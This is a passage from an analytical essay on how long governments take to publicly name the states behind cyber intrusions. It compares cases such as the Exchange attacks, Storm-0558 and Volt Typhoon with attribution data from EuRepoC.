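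Volexity and a Danish firm, Dubex, each found parts of the attack and warned Microsoft. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, dates Dubex's report to 27 January, less than ten days after Dubex made its discovery. On 18 February DevCore sent Microsoft a draft of the advisory it wanted to publish and asked when the fixes would be ready. Microsoft planned to release them on 9 March.

The attacks had begun to spread before Microsoft released the fixes on 2 March, a week earlier than planned. On 27 February, security researchers noticed an increase in unusual web shells. According to ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), a group called Tick was using the flaws the next day, and three more groups, LuckyMouse, Calypso and Winnti, quickly followed.

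Microsoft named a culprit on 2 March 2021, the day it disclosed the Exchange attacks. *New nation-state cyberattacks* (Microsoft, 2021) blamed a state-sponsored group that "operates from China", which the company called Hafnium. A technical post by Microsoft (2021) expressed "high confidence" in this attribution, based on the group's choice of victims and its methods. Hafnium had mostly targeted organisations in the United States, including law firms, defence contractors, universities and infectious-disease researchers. Microsoft had briefed American agencies, so the government knew of the company's conclusion by 2 March at the latest.

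Microsoft also warned that other states and criminals would quickly attack anyone who had not installed the fixes. The next day, ESET saw many more groups scanning for vulnerable servers and breaking into them. On 5 March Microsoft updated its technical post to report attacks by "multiple malicious actors beyond HAFNIUM". ESET's *Number of APT groups exploiting the latest Exchange vulnerabilities grows* soon counted more than ten groups and reported signs of the attacks in over 115 countries.

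In April, the US government announced that it had removed web shells from other people's servers with a court's approval, but it still did not publicly blame China or any other state. No earlier American statement blaming the Chinese state, even a hedged one, has turned up.

On 19 July, the White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) attributed the espionage "with a high degree of confidence" to hackers affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. The European Union, NATO, Britain and several other allies joined the accusation the same day. The Justice Department also announced charges against four MSS hackers, but for a separate campaign that had lasted several years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who did it?* noted that the accusation came without sanctions on China.

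The lag for the Exchange attacks depends on what counts as discovering them. Counting from DevCore's report gives about 195 days, but DevCore had reported flaws in the product, not an attack. Dubex recognised an actual attack in the second half of January, which gives between 173 and 182 days. The lag would be somewhat longer if Volexity noticed the hackers first. About six months is a reasonable figure, and Microsoft needed roughly the first six weeks of it to prepare the fixes before it could safely tell the public.

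### Which group had broken into which server?

In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), held the evening before the Exchange announcement, a reporter asked why this attribution had taken longer than the administration's earlier ones. An official said the government wanted to be highly confident before it accused anyone, because the hackers had compromised tens of thousands of systems and some people on the MSS payroll were also extorting money for themselves. The government also wanted to publish technical advice at the same time and to persuade allies to join the attribution, which the official thought was the most important reason.

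As the attacks spread, it became harder for investigators to be confident about who was responsible. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. When only one group has a zero-day, investigators who find that it was used on a server have a good idea of who was there. But on 28 February, two days before Microsoft released its fixes, groups other than Hafnium began to use the Exchange flaws too. From then on, investigators could infer very little about an attacker from the use of these flaws. ESET noted that these early groups could not have worked out the attack by studying the fixes, so they had all somehow obtained the details beforehand.

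Investigators therefore had to look at what the intruders did after they got in. Several groups had sometimes entered the same server, so a company that found two web shells and learned that someone had stolen its email could not assume that the owner of either shell was the thief. The passwords that protect web shells were a useful clue. Palo Alto Networks found six different ones among the shells that hackers had installed in the last days before the fixes, and used them to separate the activity into clusters. But a password that links a set of intrusions does not necessarily identify the people behind them. Investigators later faced a smaller version of the same problem at the Electoral Commission.

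Security firms could not easily combine their findings because each used its own names for the hacking groups. Since January, FireEye had been following three clusters, which it labelled UNC2639, UNC2640 and UNC2643, without saying where the hackers were. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* explained that outsiders could not tell whether these were the groups ESET had seen or additional ones. One of them could have been Hafnium under another name.

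Most of the groups appeared to be linked to China, which made a general accusation against the country easier than a specific one. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, also described Tick, LuckyMouse and Calypso as Chinese. An analyst could be fairly sure that hackers linked to China were responsible for the early attacks without being able to say which group had stolen from a particular victim, or whether the groups all answered to the same ministry. Criminals soon made attribution harder still, and ESET found one cryptocurrency-mining operation among the groups that began attacking after the fixes were released.

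The White House dealt with this by blaming MSS-affiliated hackers for what happened "before Microsoft released its security updates" but not holding them directly responsible for the widespread attacks that followed. In the Australian Government's *Australia joins international partners in attribution of malicious cyber activity to China* (2021), ministers went a little further. They blamed the MSS itself and said that it had opened the door to "a range of other actors".

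The American account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. The White House said that MSS-affiliated hackers had compromised "tens of thousands of computers and networks" before Microsoft released the fixes, but on the day of the release Microsoft called the attacks "limited and targeted". Both could be true if most of the compromises happened in the last few days of February and on 1 March, and Microsoft had not yet seen their full extent. Fortune (2021) says that the attack "exploded" between late February and early March. But in those same days, ESET saw other groups start to use the flaws. Either the government believed that the MSS was behind several of the groups, which would be consistent with the plural "actors", or it attributed to the MSS some intrusions that belonged to others. It has not published enough evidence for an outsider to tell which.

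### The two cases side by side

| | SolarWinds | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | late November 2020 | January 2021 |
| Disclosure | 13 December 2020 | 2 March 2021 |
| Corporate naming | FireEye blamed a state but named none | 2 March 2021, by Microsoft (same day) |
| First hedged official statement | 5 January 2021 (23 days) | none found |
| Full naming | 15 April 2021, Russia's SVR (123 days) | 19 July 2021, China's MSS (139 days) |
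| Discovery to full naming | about 4½ months | about 6 months |
| Penalties on the same day | sanctions and expulsions, partly for other conduct | none for the Exchange attacks |

*Days in brackets run from disclosure.*

The time from disclosure to full naming differed by only 16 days between the two cases. The timing of the first official statements differed more. American agencies made a statement about Russia's role after three weeks, but apparently said nothing comparable about China for four and a half months. This is probably partly because more groups were involved in the Exchange attacks. In January the agencies could blame a single actor for "most or all" of the SolarWinds compromises. Three weeks after the Exchange disclosure, they faced more than ten groups, and a statement that the attacks were "likely Chinese in origin" would have been true of some intrusions and false of others.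 They could still have made a narrower statement about Hafnium, as Microsoft had.

Microsoft's accusation did not obviously hurry the US government. The company named a group in China on the first day, and the government took 139 days to reach a conclusion that, in Fortune's words, "appears to support" Microsoft's. FireEye did not name a culprit for SolarWinds, and the government was slightly faster in that case. Two cases are too few to show that corporate naming makes no difference, especially since the Exchange attacks were harder to untangle. An early accusation by a company might reduce the pressure on a government, because the public already has a culprit and network defenders have the technical details.

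A reporter on the July call asked why the United States had penalised Russia so strongly for SolarWinds but was only naming China, even though the Exchange operation looked so reckless. The official did not rule out further action, but said that no single measure by one country would change China's behaviour, so the administration had first concentrated on getting other countries to join it. Allies had also backed the US action over SolarWinds in April, with Australia and the European Union issuing statements that morning. But allied participation was much of the purpose of the July announcement, and officials said that recruiting the allies had taken "a number of months".

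## Why were some intrusions attributed within weeks and others only after years?

The US Treasury learned on 8 December 2024 that hackers had got into its computers, and it blamed China 22 days later. Hackers attacked Austria's foreign ministry around the start of 2020, and officials first confirmed in July 2026 that they were Russian.

How quickly a government names the state behind an intrusion seems to depend more on the kind of document it uses than on the other plausible reasons for speed. The quickest accusations appeared in technical warnings and in a routine notice to Congress, while the slowest came with summoned ambassadors and statements from allies. A government may also act faster because investigators already know the hacking group, the law obliges the victim to report the breach, other victims need a warning, or it has little to lose by offending the accused state. Each of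 these four reasons fits some of the cases since 2023, but other cases contradict it.

### Volt Typhoon and the Treasury

On 24 May 2023 the United States and its allies published an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers hiding in the networks of American critical infrastructure. They named the state in its title, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land* (2023). "Living off the land" means using legitimate tools already installed on a computer, which leaves little malware for defenders to find. *U.S. and International Partners Release Advisory on PRC State-Sponsored Malicious Cyber Activity* (Masse, 2023), a notice from a CISA official, lists agencies from all the Five Eyes countries as signatories and links to a blog post that Microsoft published the same day.

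The agencies disclosed the activity and named China at the same time, so the lag from disclosure was zero. The lag from discovery is unknown because they described the activity only as "recently discovered". They controlled when the public found out and could investigate in private until they were ready to name China, so the zero lag is little evidence of how fast they worked.

The dates are better documented in the Treasury case. BeyondTrust, which supplied the department's remote technical support software, told it on 8 December 2024 that hackers had obtained a key protecting the service. The key let them override the service's security, control some employees' workstations and open unclassified documents. On 30 December the Treasury Department (2024) wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that "available indicators" pointed to "a China state-sponsored" hacking group. The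 department did not say who had reached that conclusion, although it was working with the FBI, CISA, the intelligence agencies and outside investigators.

The Treasury addressed the letter to two senators, but it counts as a public attribution because Fortune (2024) reported it the same day, along with comments from a Treasury spokesperson. BeyondTrust must have noticed the theft of its key before it told the Treasury, so the lag from discovery was a little longer than 22 days.

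### Storm-0558

In 2023 the State Department discovered that hackers were reading its email. The best source on what followed is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private body that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use these keys to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let tokens signed with it open government and business mailboxes too. The hackers got into the accounts of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They also downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

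State Department analysts noticed unusual access to mailboxes on 15 June 2023. They contacted Microsoft the next day, after an alert they had built, Big Yellow Taxi, went off several times. By 26 June Microsoft had recognised infrastructure belonging to Storm-0558. On 11 July, 26 days after the discovery, it publicly blamed a Chinese state-backed group, according to Fortune's *China government hackers worked for months to infiltrate Microsoft accounts* (2023).

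The US government did not follow with a public attribution. On 12 July State Department spokesman Matthew Miller confirmed the breach but would not say who was behind it. The Washington Examiner's *US officials confirm China targeted State Department emails ahead of Blinken trip* reported that unnamed officials had meanwhile told The New York Times that the hackers were probably connected to China's military or spy services.

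Eight days later, Rob Joyce, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told a security conference, "It is China doing espionage", according to Slashdot's *Hacking of Government Email Was Traditional Espionage, NSA Official Says*. This was as blunt as Bolton's remark about OPM. But on 28 September Miller said, "We have not made an attribution at this point". Silicon UK's *Chinese Hackers Stole 60,000 US State Department Emails* also quoted him as having "no reason to doubt" Microsoft's attribution.

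Because of Miller's statement, it makes sense to record Joyce's remark separately and measure the lag to the Board's report, which described Storm-0558 as a group associated with the Chinese government. The Department of Homeland Security published the report on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024). That makes the lag 292 days, or 35 if Joyce's remark counts as the attribution.

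Even the Board's report is a rather weak accusation. Its main subject was Microsoft's poor security, and it mentioned China's responsibility mostly as background.

### Salt Typhoon

How long attribution took in the Salt Typhoon case also depends on whether one counts naming the country or naming the Chinese companies involved. Press reports in autumn 2024 revealed that the hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and within weeks the FBI and CISA blamed people affiliated with China. The United States sanctioned a Chinese company in January 2025. Britain's NCSC and its partners published a fuller list, naming three companies, in August 2025, most of a year after the first reports.

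### The Czech foreign ministry

On 28 May 2025 the Czech government blamed China for hacking an unclassified network of its foreign ministry. The Czech Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Government of the Czech Republic on the Cyber Attack* identified the hackers as APT31, the group that Britain had accused of spying on members of parliament. The Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB (2025), said the activity had gone on since at least 2022.

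The Czech delay of about three years can't be fairly compared with Volt Typhoon's because it is counted from the hackers' entry, not from disclosure. Neither the ministry nor NÚKIB appears to have said when anybody noticed the hackers, and no earlier disclosure of the breach has turned up. If the Czech government revealed the breach and named China in the same statement, its lag from disclosure was zero, the same as for Volt Typhoon.

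Repairs may explain some of the delay. NÚKIB's director, Lukáš Kintr, said that his agency and all three Czech intelligence services had investigated both to identify the source of the attack and to secure the network. The ministry had a new communication system in place by the time of the announcement, according to Fortune (2025). The Electoral Commission also did not disclose its breach until it had removed the intruder.

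### Old intrusions and new accusations in 2026

On 13 July 2026 the European Union accused the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, of controlling several hacking groups, including Turla. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published the accusation in its *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*. CyberScoop reported that individual member states and the United Kingdom took action the same day.

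In its *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026), the French Foreign Ministry blamed an FSB unit for targeting the armed forces ministry's email accounts since 2017. French authorities also linked the unit to a 2018 attack on their embassy in Moscow and a 2019 breach of a server used by the courts, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*. In April 2025, France had blamed Russian military intelligence for operations going back to 2015.

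Austria confirmed a day later that Turla was behind the attack on its foreign ministry. The hackers had taken internal information relating to Russia, according to News.at's *Cyber-Angriff* (2026). The EU and Britain also blamed the 16th Centre for a failed December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid, as Grosswald's *EU Names FSB Centre 16 for a Decade of Cyber Sabotage* (2026) noted. That attack was attempted sabotage, not espionage.

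The US Justice Department made a comparable announcement on 26 August 2026, when it said it had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, which a company in Nanjing operated. *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 based on a Reuters report, says the company's customers included China's civilian intelligence service and its armed forces. American officials listed an attempt to hack NASA in August 2019, break-ins at three Energy Department laboratories in August 2024 and a failed attempt to hack the Senate in March 2026. If these were the first accusations in each case, the delays ranged from five months to seven years.

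When governments attribute several attacks at once, the lag for each one is hard to interpret. On one day in July, European governments blamed the same Russian service for a seven-month-old attack in Poland, another attack more than six years old and a third that began in 2017. The Polish case looks faster because it happened closer to the day the governments had chosen, not because anyone investigated it more urgently. Averaging the attacks as separate cases would count one slow decision several times.

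In 2025, Singapore said that a group called UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. The security firm Mandiant had linked the group to China, but the Singaporean government has not named a state. Under the rule used for APT31, this is technical attribution, because no government seems to have tied UNC3886 to a state beforehand.

| Case | Clock starts | State named | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
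| Volt Typhoon | 24 May 2023 (disclosure) | 24 May 2023, China | none |
| US Treasury | 8 December 2024 (Treasury notified) | 30 December 2024, China | 22 days |
| Salt Typhoon | autumn 2024 (press reports) | autumn 2024, China | weeks |
| Storm-0558 | 15 June 2023 (discovery) | 2 April 2024, China | 292 days |
| Czech foreign ministry | 2022 (entry) | 28 May 2025, China | 29 to 41 months |
| Austrian foreign ministry | turn of 2019–20 (attack) | July 2026, Russia | about 6½ years |
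| French armed forces ministry | 2017 (first targeting) | 13 July 2026, Russia | about 9 years |
| Singapore, UNC3886 | 2025 (disclosure) | not named | open |

*Only the Treasury and Storm-0558 figures run from discovery, or close to it.*

### A group that investigators already know

Familiarity with a group helps investigators attribute its intrusions quickly. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft could compare the intruders' infrastructure with earlier cases, and it reached a conclusion within eleven days of the intrusion's discovery. Security researchers had followed the group for more than 20 years. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the industry links the group to Operation Aurora.

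Yet the US government took nine and a half months to name China as the state behind a breach by one of the world's most familiar groups. It may have needed some of that time for its own investigation, since Microsoft was still helping the FBI strengthen the evidence against the group. But Joyce was confident enough to blame China publicly after five weeks.

APT31 and Turla also count against this explanation. Britain had publicly tied APT31 to China in 2021, before the start date the Czech government gave for the hack of its foreign ministry. Turla is one of the FSB's best-known groups, according to Krone's *Austria Confirms Attacks by Russian Hackers*, yet Austria took more than six years to attribute the intrusion.

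Volt Typhoon is a partial exception because the agencies named China the day they disclosed the activity, even though they described it as newly found. This would be strong evidence that governments can attribute an intrusion quickly without already knowing the group, but the agencies didn't say when they discovered the activity. They may have spent months studying the hackers before disclosing it.

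Recognising the group behind an intrusion may also become less useful for identifying the state. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, said after the August 2026 announcement that the number of companies selling niche hacking services had exploded over the past decade. An analyst who recognises a contractor's tools still has to find out which customer ordered the intrusion.

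### A legal duty to report

The Treasury wrote to the Senate because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to notify Congress of major incidents. Under the department's own policy, any intrusion by an APT is a major incident, so officials had to consider who the hackers were to decide whether to report the breach. The Treasury also had to send Congress another report 30 days later, which would have made it harder to stay vague for long.

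But the policy depends only on whether the hackers were an APT. The Treasury could have used that label and left out China.

Other agencies covered by the same law have kept quiet about the culprit. The act was already in force in 2015, when the administration decided not to blame China for the OPM breach. It also applied to the State Department in 2023, although the department may have classified the Storm-0558 breach differently. In March 2026 the FBI notified Congress that hackers had accessed its networks and reached material related to people under investigation. That notice did not lead directly to an official public accusation, though the American press later attributed the breach to China, according to Antena 3.

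The Electoral Commission case shows the limits of a reporting duty even more clearly, since the Commission's regulator still called the hackers "unknown" after ministers had blamed China. Such laws can force a victim to disclose an intrusion, but they don't oblige a government to name the state behind it. The Volt Typhoon advisory named China without any such disclosure to prompt it.

### Warning other victims

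Volt Typhoon best supports the idea that governments go public quickly when others are in danger. The hackers were using ordinary tools inside many separate networks, so the agencies could not remove them all centrally, and each network's owner had to know what to look for. In February 2024 CISA and its partners reported that the activity they had described earlier was part of a broader campaign, which suggests that the first warning covered only part of it.

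American and allied agencies issued a similar warning in July 2026, about Russian hackers who were still stealing email from nuclear scientists, defence contractors and US government employees. On vulnerable systems, opening a message was enough to let the hackers take three months of the victim's email and the organisation's whole address directory. Antena 3's *Avertisment din SUA*, which relayed a CNN report, noted that the warning might also lead to the discovery of more victims and help the agencies assess the damage. But the agencies were not necessarily quick, since Thai police had arrested an alleged member of the group about eight months earlier.

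The need to warn was weaker with Storm-0558. By 3 July 2023 Microsoft had revoked the stolen key and fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to install anything to block the hackers. The company also privately told the affected organisations that the hackers were affiliated with China.

Some people mistook these private notices for spam. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, thought Microsoft's email looked suspicious, so he changed his password without using the link. He only learned from the FBI a month later that hackers had got into his account. A clear public statement from the government might have made the notices more believable, though the NCSC worried that some victims would ignore them even after wide press coverage.

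The 2021 Exchange attacks contradict the explanation most directly. Tens of thousands of servers were in danger, but the US government took 139 days to name China. Defenders can use a list of malicious files and addresses without knowing which state is responsible. Knowing the state helps an organisation judge whether it is a likely target, but that benefit was apparently not enough to make the government name China sooner.

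In the Treasury case, by contrast, BeyondTrust had already taken the compromised service offline, and Treasury's letter to the Senate contained no advice for other potential victims. Treasury still named China in that letter, within 22 days.

### The cost of offending the accused state

Diplomacy could explain why the State Department would not blame China in the summer of 2023. Its analysts quickly realised that the hackers had targeted officials preparing the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, for a visit to Beijing. He travelled in June as planned, and Raimondo, whose email the hackers had read, went to China at the end of August. The department had an obvious interest in keeping those meetings calm.

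However, American agencies had publicly accused China over Volt Typhoon on 24 May, just over three weeks before Blinken's trip. The diplomatic situation was nearly the same then, so if fear of offending Beijing kept the government quiet in July, it should have had a similar effect in May.

American officials may have been quicker to name the state when the hacking went beyond ordinary espionage. Joyce called the email theft "what nation-states do", and officials had talked about OPM in the same way. They were less likely to accept hackers hiding in American infrastructure as normal spying. However, the Treasury breach also looked like ordinary espionage, and the department named China in three weeks.

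The Czech and Austrian governments did not obviously have much to lose by naming the state responsible either. Bloomberg Tax's *Czechs Blame China for Cyberattack Against Foreign Ministry* (2025) noted that the Czech government had already angered Beijing repeatedly with its criticism of human rights abuses and ties with Taiwan. When Austria blamed Russia, its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that the public had "a right to know where the threat is coming from" and that her government was not hiding behind "diplomatic platitudes". She did not explain why naming Russia had taken more than six years.

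Accused states often respond mainly with words. After the August 2026 announcement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the American statement "lacks evidence" and accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*, in the state-run Global Times). The United States can disregard such responses more easily than a small country that depends on trade with China. Singapore's decision to name UNC3886 but not a state fits that pattern, though one case can't establish it. The expected consequences may help to decide whether a government names a state at all, but they are a much worse predictor of how long the naming takes.

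### Who makes the accusation

The officials who named China quickly did not have to prepare a punishment first. Cyber agencies wrote the Volt Typhoon advisory to help network defenders. The Treasury's assistant secretary for management signed the department's letter to the Senate as part of its reporting duties. The FBI and CISA made the first official statements about Salt Typhoon months before the sanctions.

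The Czech government accused China after completing what it called a "national attribution process", and summoned the Chinese ambassador the same day. Its NATO allies also supported it that day in *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025). NATO's website dates the statement 28 May but lists its last update as 27 May, so the allies had probably agreed the text in advance.

The July 2026 accusation against Russia was larger still, involving all 27 EU members and a sanctions package coordinated with Britain, although OCCRP pointed out that the 16th Centre itself was not on the sanctions list. *Germany summons Russian ambassador over cyberattacks targeting EU countries* (Şimşek, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman who said that analysis by German intelligence agencies had proved that the FSB unit had compromised German institutions. She did not say when they had proved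 it. If it was well before July, Germany could have accused Russia earlier, but without the sanctions or the other governments.

The type of document explains only part of the difference in timing. The Cyber Safety Review Board imposed no penalty on China and needed no ally's agreement, but its report on Storm-0558 came out more than nine months after the intrusion was discovered. The Board spent most of that time reviewing Microsoft. The government did not announce the review until 11 August 2023, and the Board then interviewed 20 organisations and experts. By then the NSA's director of cybersecurity had told an audience that China was responsible.

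## How typical are the famous cases?

Seven of the cases described so far have a discovery date that the victim published or that outsiders can estimate. From shortest attribution lag to longest, they are the US Treasury (about three weeks), SolarWinds, Exchange, Storm-0558, the Electoral Commission, OPM and Google, whose lag is still open-ended. The median is Storm-0558, at about nine and a half months.

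These seven cases are a poor sample, since people remember them for being large or embarrassing. This could bias the result in either direction. A big breach attracts more investigators, but accusing a state over one also has larger consequences, which may make ministers more cautious.

Data on thousands of incidents seem to show a shorter delay. According to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident and the average is falling, though some take 50 months or longer. But most of these attributions come from companies and other non-government sources, and many of them do not name a state, so the figure does not show that governments normally name the culprit within four months or that OPM was unusual.

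### What the four-month figure measures

EuRepoC's researchers search more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts every day for reports of cyber incidents. Version 1.3 of their *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, with 60 variables on their political, legal and technical features. Attributions are in a separate file, where one incident can have several rows because more than one party may have blamed somebody for it.

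The tracker covers only attributions that EuRepoC has recorded since 2022, and it counts each one separately. If a security firm, an unnamed official and a minister all blame someone for the same breach, the tracker counts three attributions, each with its own delay.

Security firms make most of the attributions that come from democracies, and governments come a distant second. Slovakia has the largest share of any EU country mainly because a big cybersecurity company has its headquarters there, not because its government is willing to accuse other states.

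The tracker also includes hackers who claim their own attacks. Ransomware gangs often identify themselves to pressure victims to pay. In *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, a review of that year's EuRepoC data, Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026) found that the most active attacker in Europe was NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic until they fail. It claimed attacks on two German railway companies on its Telegram account. A group can post such a claim within hours, which shortens the typical delay even though no government has said anything. Of the 41 ransomware attacks in the EU that year, 23 were publicly attributed to a particular gang, but such attributions mostly don't name a country.

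According to EuRepoC, leaks and hackers' own claims tend to come sooner after an incident starts, while official and legal attributions take longer. Legal attributions must meet a higher standard of proof. For example, anyone on an EU sanctions list can challenge the listing before the European Court of Justice, so EuRepoC explains that the EU needs a case that will survive in court.

The delay for a single breach can vary widely depending on whether it is measured to the first media reports or to the official statement. Hackers got into the systems of Germany's air traffic control in August 2024, and media reports pointed to Russia shortly afterwards. The German government officially blamed APT28, a group working for the Russian state, in 2025. Rottinger and colleagues do not give the date, so the official delay was somewhere between 4 and 17 months. Counting from the breach to the media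 reports instead would make the delay much shorter and lower any average that includes this case.

The choice of starting point has the opposite effect. Counting from the start of the incident, as EuRepoC does, lengthens the measured delay in espionage cases such as the Electoral Commission's. It makes almost no difference for an attack that knocks a website offline, because the victim notices immediately. Such attacks are common in the data, and more than 69% of the operations that EuRepoC attributed to Russian actors in 2025 had some disruptive element. Attributions made within four months are therefore probably weighted towards attacks that victims noticed immediately.

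A researcher could use the attribution file to find official statements that blame a state, but would probably still have to look up each case's discovery date to calculate the attribution lag as defined here.

### Which accusations come from governments?

In August 2023, Rupp and Paulus found 259 incidents in EuRepoC's database that the attacked country's government or another of its state bodies had attributed. The later dataset contains 3,416 incidents, which suggests that governments supplied the attribution in roughly one case in ten. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different dates and some of the culprits may not be states.

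Their own count of 164 accusations is a better guide to what governments do.

| Country | First accusation | Accusations to May 2023 | Government bodies that made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2014 | 109 | 14 |
| Germany | 2015 | 32 | 3 |
| Australia | 2017 | 17 | 6 |
| Japan | 2017 | 6 | 4 |

*The German figure includes declarations that the EU made on behalf of its members.*

The table shows the number of announcements, which could be higher or lower than the number of intrusions. Rupp and Paulus count each channel separately, and 32% of the American accusations came out through several channels at once. But they count a statement about a whole campaign only once, however many victims it covers.

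Governments most often made accusations through technical advisories and reports, although Australia and Japan preferred political statements. In the United States, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, made accusations most often, while the State Department took part in only about 13%. A typical American accusation is therefore a warning from a cyber or law enforcement agency, and the White House announcements about SolarWinds and Exchange were unusual.

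Rupp and Paulus list every accusation in an annex, with the channel and the government body responsible. The annex helps date the end of each lag but not its beginning. Governments often mention when an operation took place, but that is closer to the date of entry than to the date of discovery. A long campaign may not have a single discovery date, because different victims noticed the hackers at different times.

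### What affects the timing?

In *Strategic Publicity?*, an honours thesis at Stanford University, Lee (2021) looked for patterns in when the US government names other states. She used a dataset of American public attributions from 2010 to 2020 that included their timing. She found that the government had no unified process for making attributions and used four separate channels: technical alerts, criminal charges, official policy statements and unofficial ones.

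Lee found no systematic effect on timing from three plausible influences: relations between the United States and the accused state, American domestic politics, and attribution by private companies. She then studied two cases in detail: Iran's Operation Ababil (a series of attacks on American banks) and Russia's Dragonfly 2.0 campaign against energy companies. In both, the timing depended partly on organisational factors specific to the agencies making the attribution. *Strategic Publicity* (2021), the abstract for her seminar at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), adds that such factors matter more than public discussion suggests.

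Her results fit the later cases fairly well. Microsoft's early accusation over the Exchange attacks did not obviously lead the US government to make its own sooner. US relations with China barely changed between Volt Typhoon and Storm-0558, but a different part of the government had to decide whether to accuse China in each case.

Two case studies can show that an agency's habits sometimes affect timing, but not how much they matter across all the cases. Lee's dataset contains only attributions that the government made, so it would omit any case in which good relations with a country persuaded officials to drop an accusation. Relations could therefore appear to have no effect on timing even if they sometimes determined whether officials made an accusation at all. Her data do include unofficial statements, which probably capture some of the cases that officials discussed but would not formally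 attribute.

### How rare are joint attributions?

Several of the best-known accusations involved many governments at once, but most attributions come from a single country. EuRepoC calls joint attributions "exceptionally rare". It counts an attribution as joint only if several countries make the assessment together, so separate statements by different governments do not qualify.

By that definition, Rottinger and colleagues found no joint attribution in 2025 of a specific incident against an EU member state. They found five for incidents elsewhere, and EU countries joined the Five Eyes in two of them. One blamed APT28 for attacks on the United Kingdom, and the other linked spyware used against Uyghur, Tibetan and Taiwanese groups to Chinese state hackers. EuRepoC tracked 179 operations against EU targets that year and 480 in the rest of the world.

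The joint attributions do not include the Czech foreign ministry case from May 2025, presumably because the Czech government made the accusation itself and the EU and NATO supported it. A joint advisory from December 2025 dealt with the Russian state's links to several hacking groups, so it does not count as an attribution of a specific incident. At least nine EU countries signed it, but Denmark did not. Nine days later, Denmark alone blamed two of the same groups for attacks on Danish organisations.

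*Re-ordering accountability* (2026), a journal article based on EuRepoC's data, uses a broader definition but still finds only twenty joint attributions between 2015 and 2025, an average of fewer than two a year. The definition includes national statements timed to coincide, joint technical advisories, joint packages of measures, and endorsements by an alliance or regional body, so the Czech case would probably count. Endorsements are the most common type. The early cases mostly concerned disruptive attacks linked to Russia, while Chinese espionage and intrusions into critical infrastructure became more prominent from 2023.

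### The cases that never get an attribution

None of these sources can measure a delay until somebody has named a culprit. Rupp and Paulus call the public record a "temporary snapshot" because some of the accusations missing from it may still come.

France shows how much this can distort the figures. *Calling Out Russia* (Jalabert, Van Puyvelde and Maguire, 2025) describes how the French government for years generally refused to name the foreign governments behind cyber attacks. Under that policy, most French cases had no official delay to include in an average. When France blamed Russian military intelligence in April 2025 for operations going back to 2015, some of them acquired delays of about ten years, counted from when they began. An average calculated before the announcement would have left out the cases with the longest delays.

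It is hard to say how many incidents remain unattributed. EuRepoC says that the vast majority of the incidents it records are eventually attributed, but Rottinger and colleagues, using the same database, describe most incidents as unattributed. Both may be right, because Rottinger and colleagues were writing in February 2026 about incidents from the previous year, which there had been little time to attribute. EuRepoC also counts a ransomware gang naming itself as an attribution.

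Espionage cases are especially likely to be missing from the data. Rottinger and colleagues think the true number of victims of Chinese hacking is much higher than the recorded number, because so many cases are never disclosed or attributed. Researchers also tend to report Chinese activity as broad campaigns that exploit one flaw in a widely used product, and EuRepoC can then record only one operation, without the individual victims. Only 4 of the 34 operations it attributed to China in 2025 targeted EU states, although Rottinger and colleagues accept that China may simply be showing restraint towards Europe.

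Leaving out intrusions for which no state is ever named makes the typical wait look shorter. Suppose a government discovers ten intrusions on the same day. It names the state responsible for six of them, after 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 41 months, and never names one for the other four. The median for the six is 4.5 months. If all ten are included, the four unnamed cases count as the longest waits, so the median falls between the fifth and sixth values, 8 and 41 months.

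The answer also depends on when the researcher looks.

| Time since discovery | Intrusions with a named state | Average among those named | Median among those named | Median for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 4 months | 4 months | at least 8 months |
| 60 months | 6 | about 10 months | 4.5 months | between 8 and 41 months |

After a year, nobody can distinguish the case that will take 41 months from the four that the government will never attribute. The cases attributed by then took an average of 4 months. That average later rises to about 10, even though the government has not become slower. If the same thing happened every year, the most recent intrusions would always appear to be attributed fastest.

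Part of the fall in EuRepoC's average may come from leaving out slow attributions that haven't happened yet, if the average groups incidents by when they started. An incident that began six months ago can only be in the data if it was attributed in less than six months. Investigators may also have become faster, as expected with better methods, but a falling average alone can't establish that. EuRepoC warns that its averages can change later as old operations are attributed.

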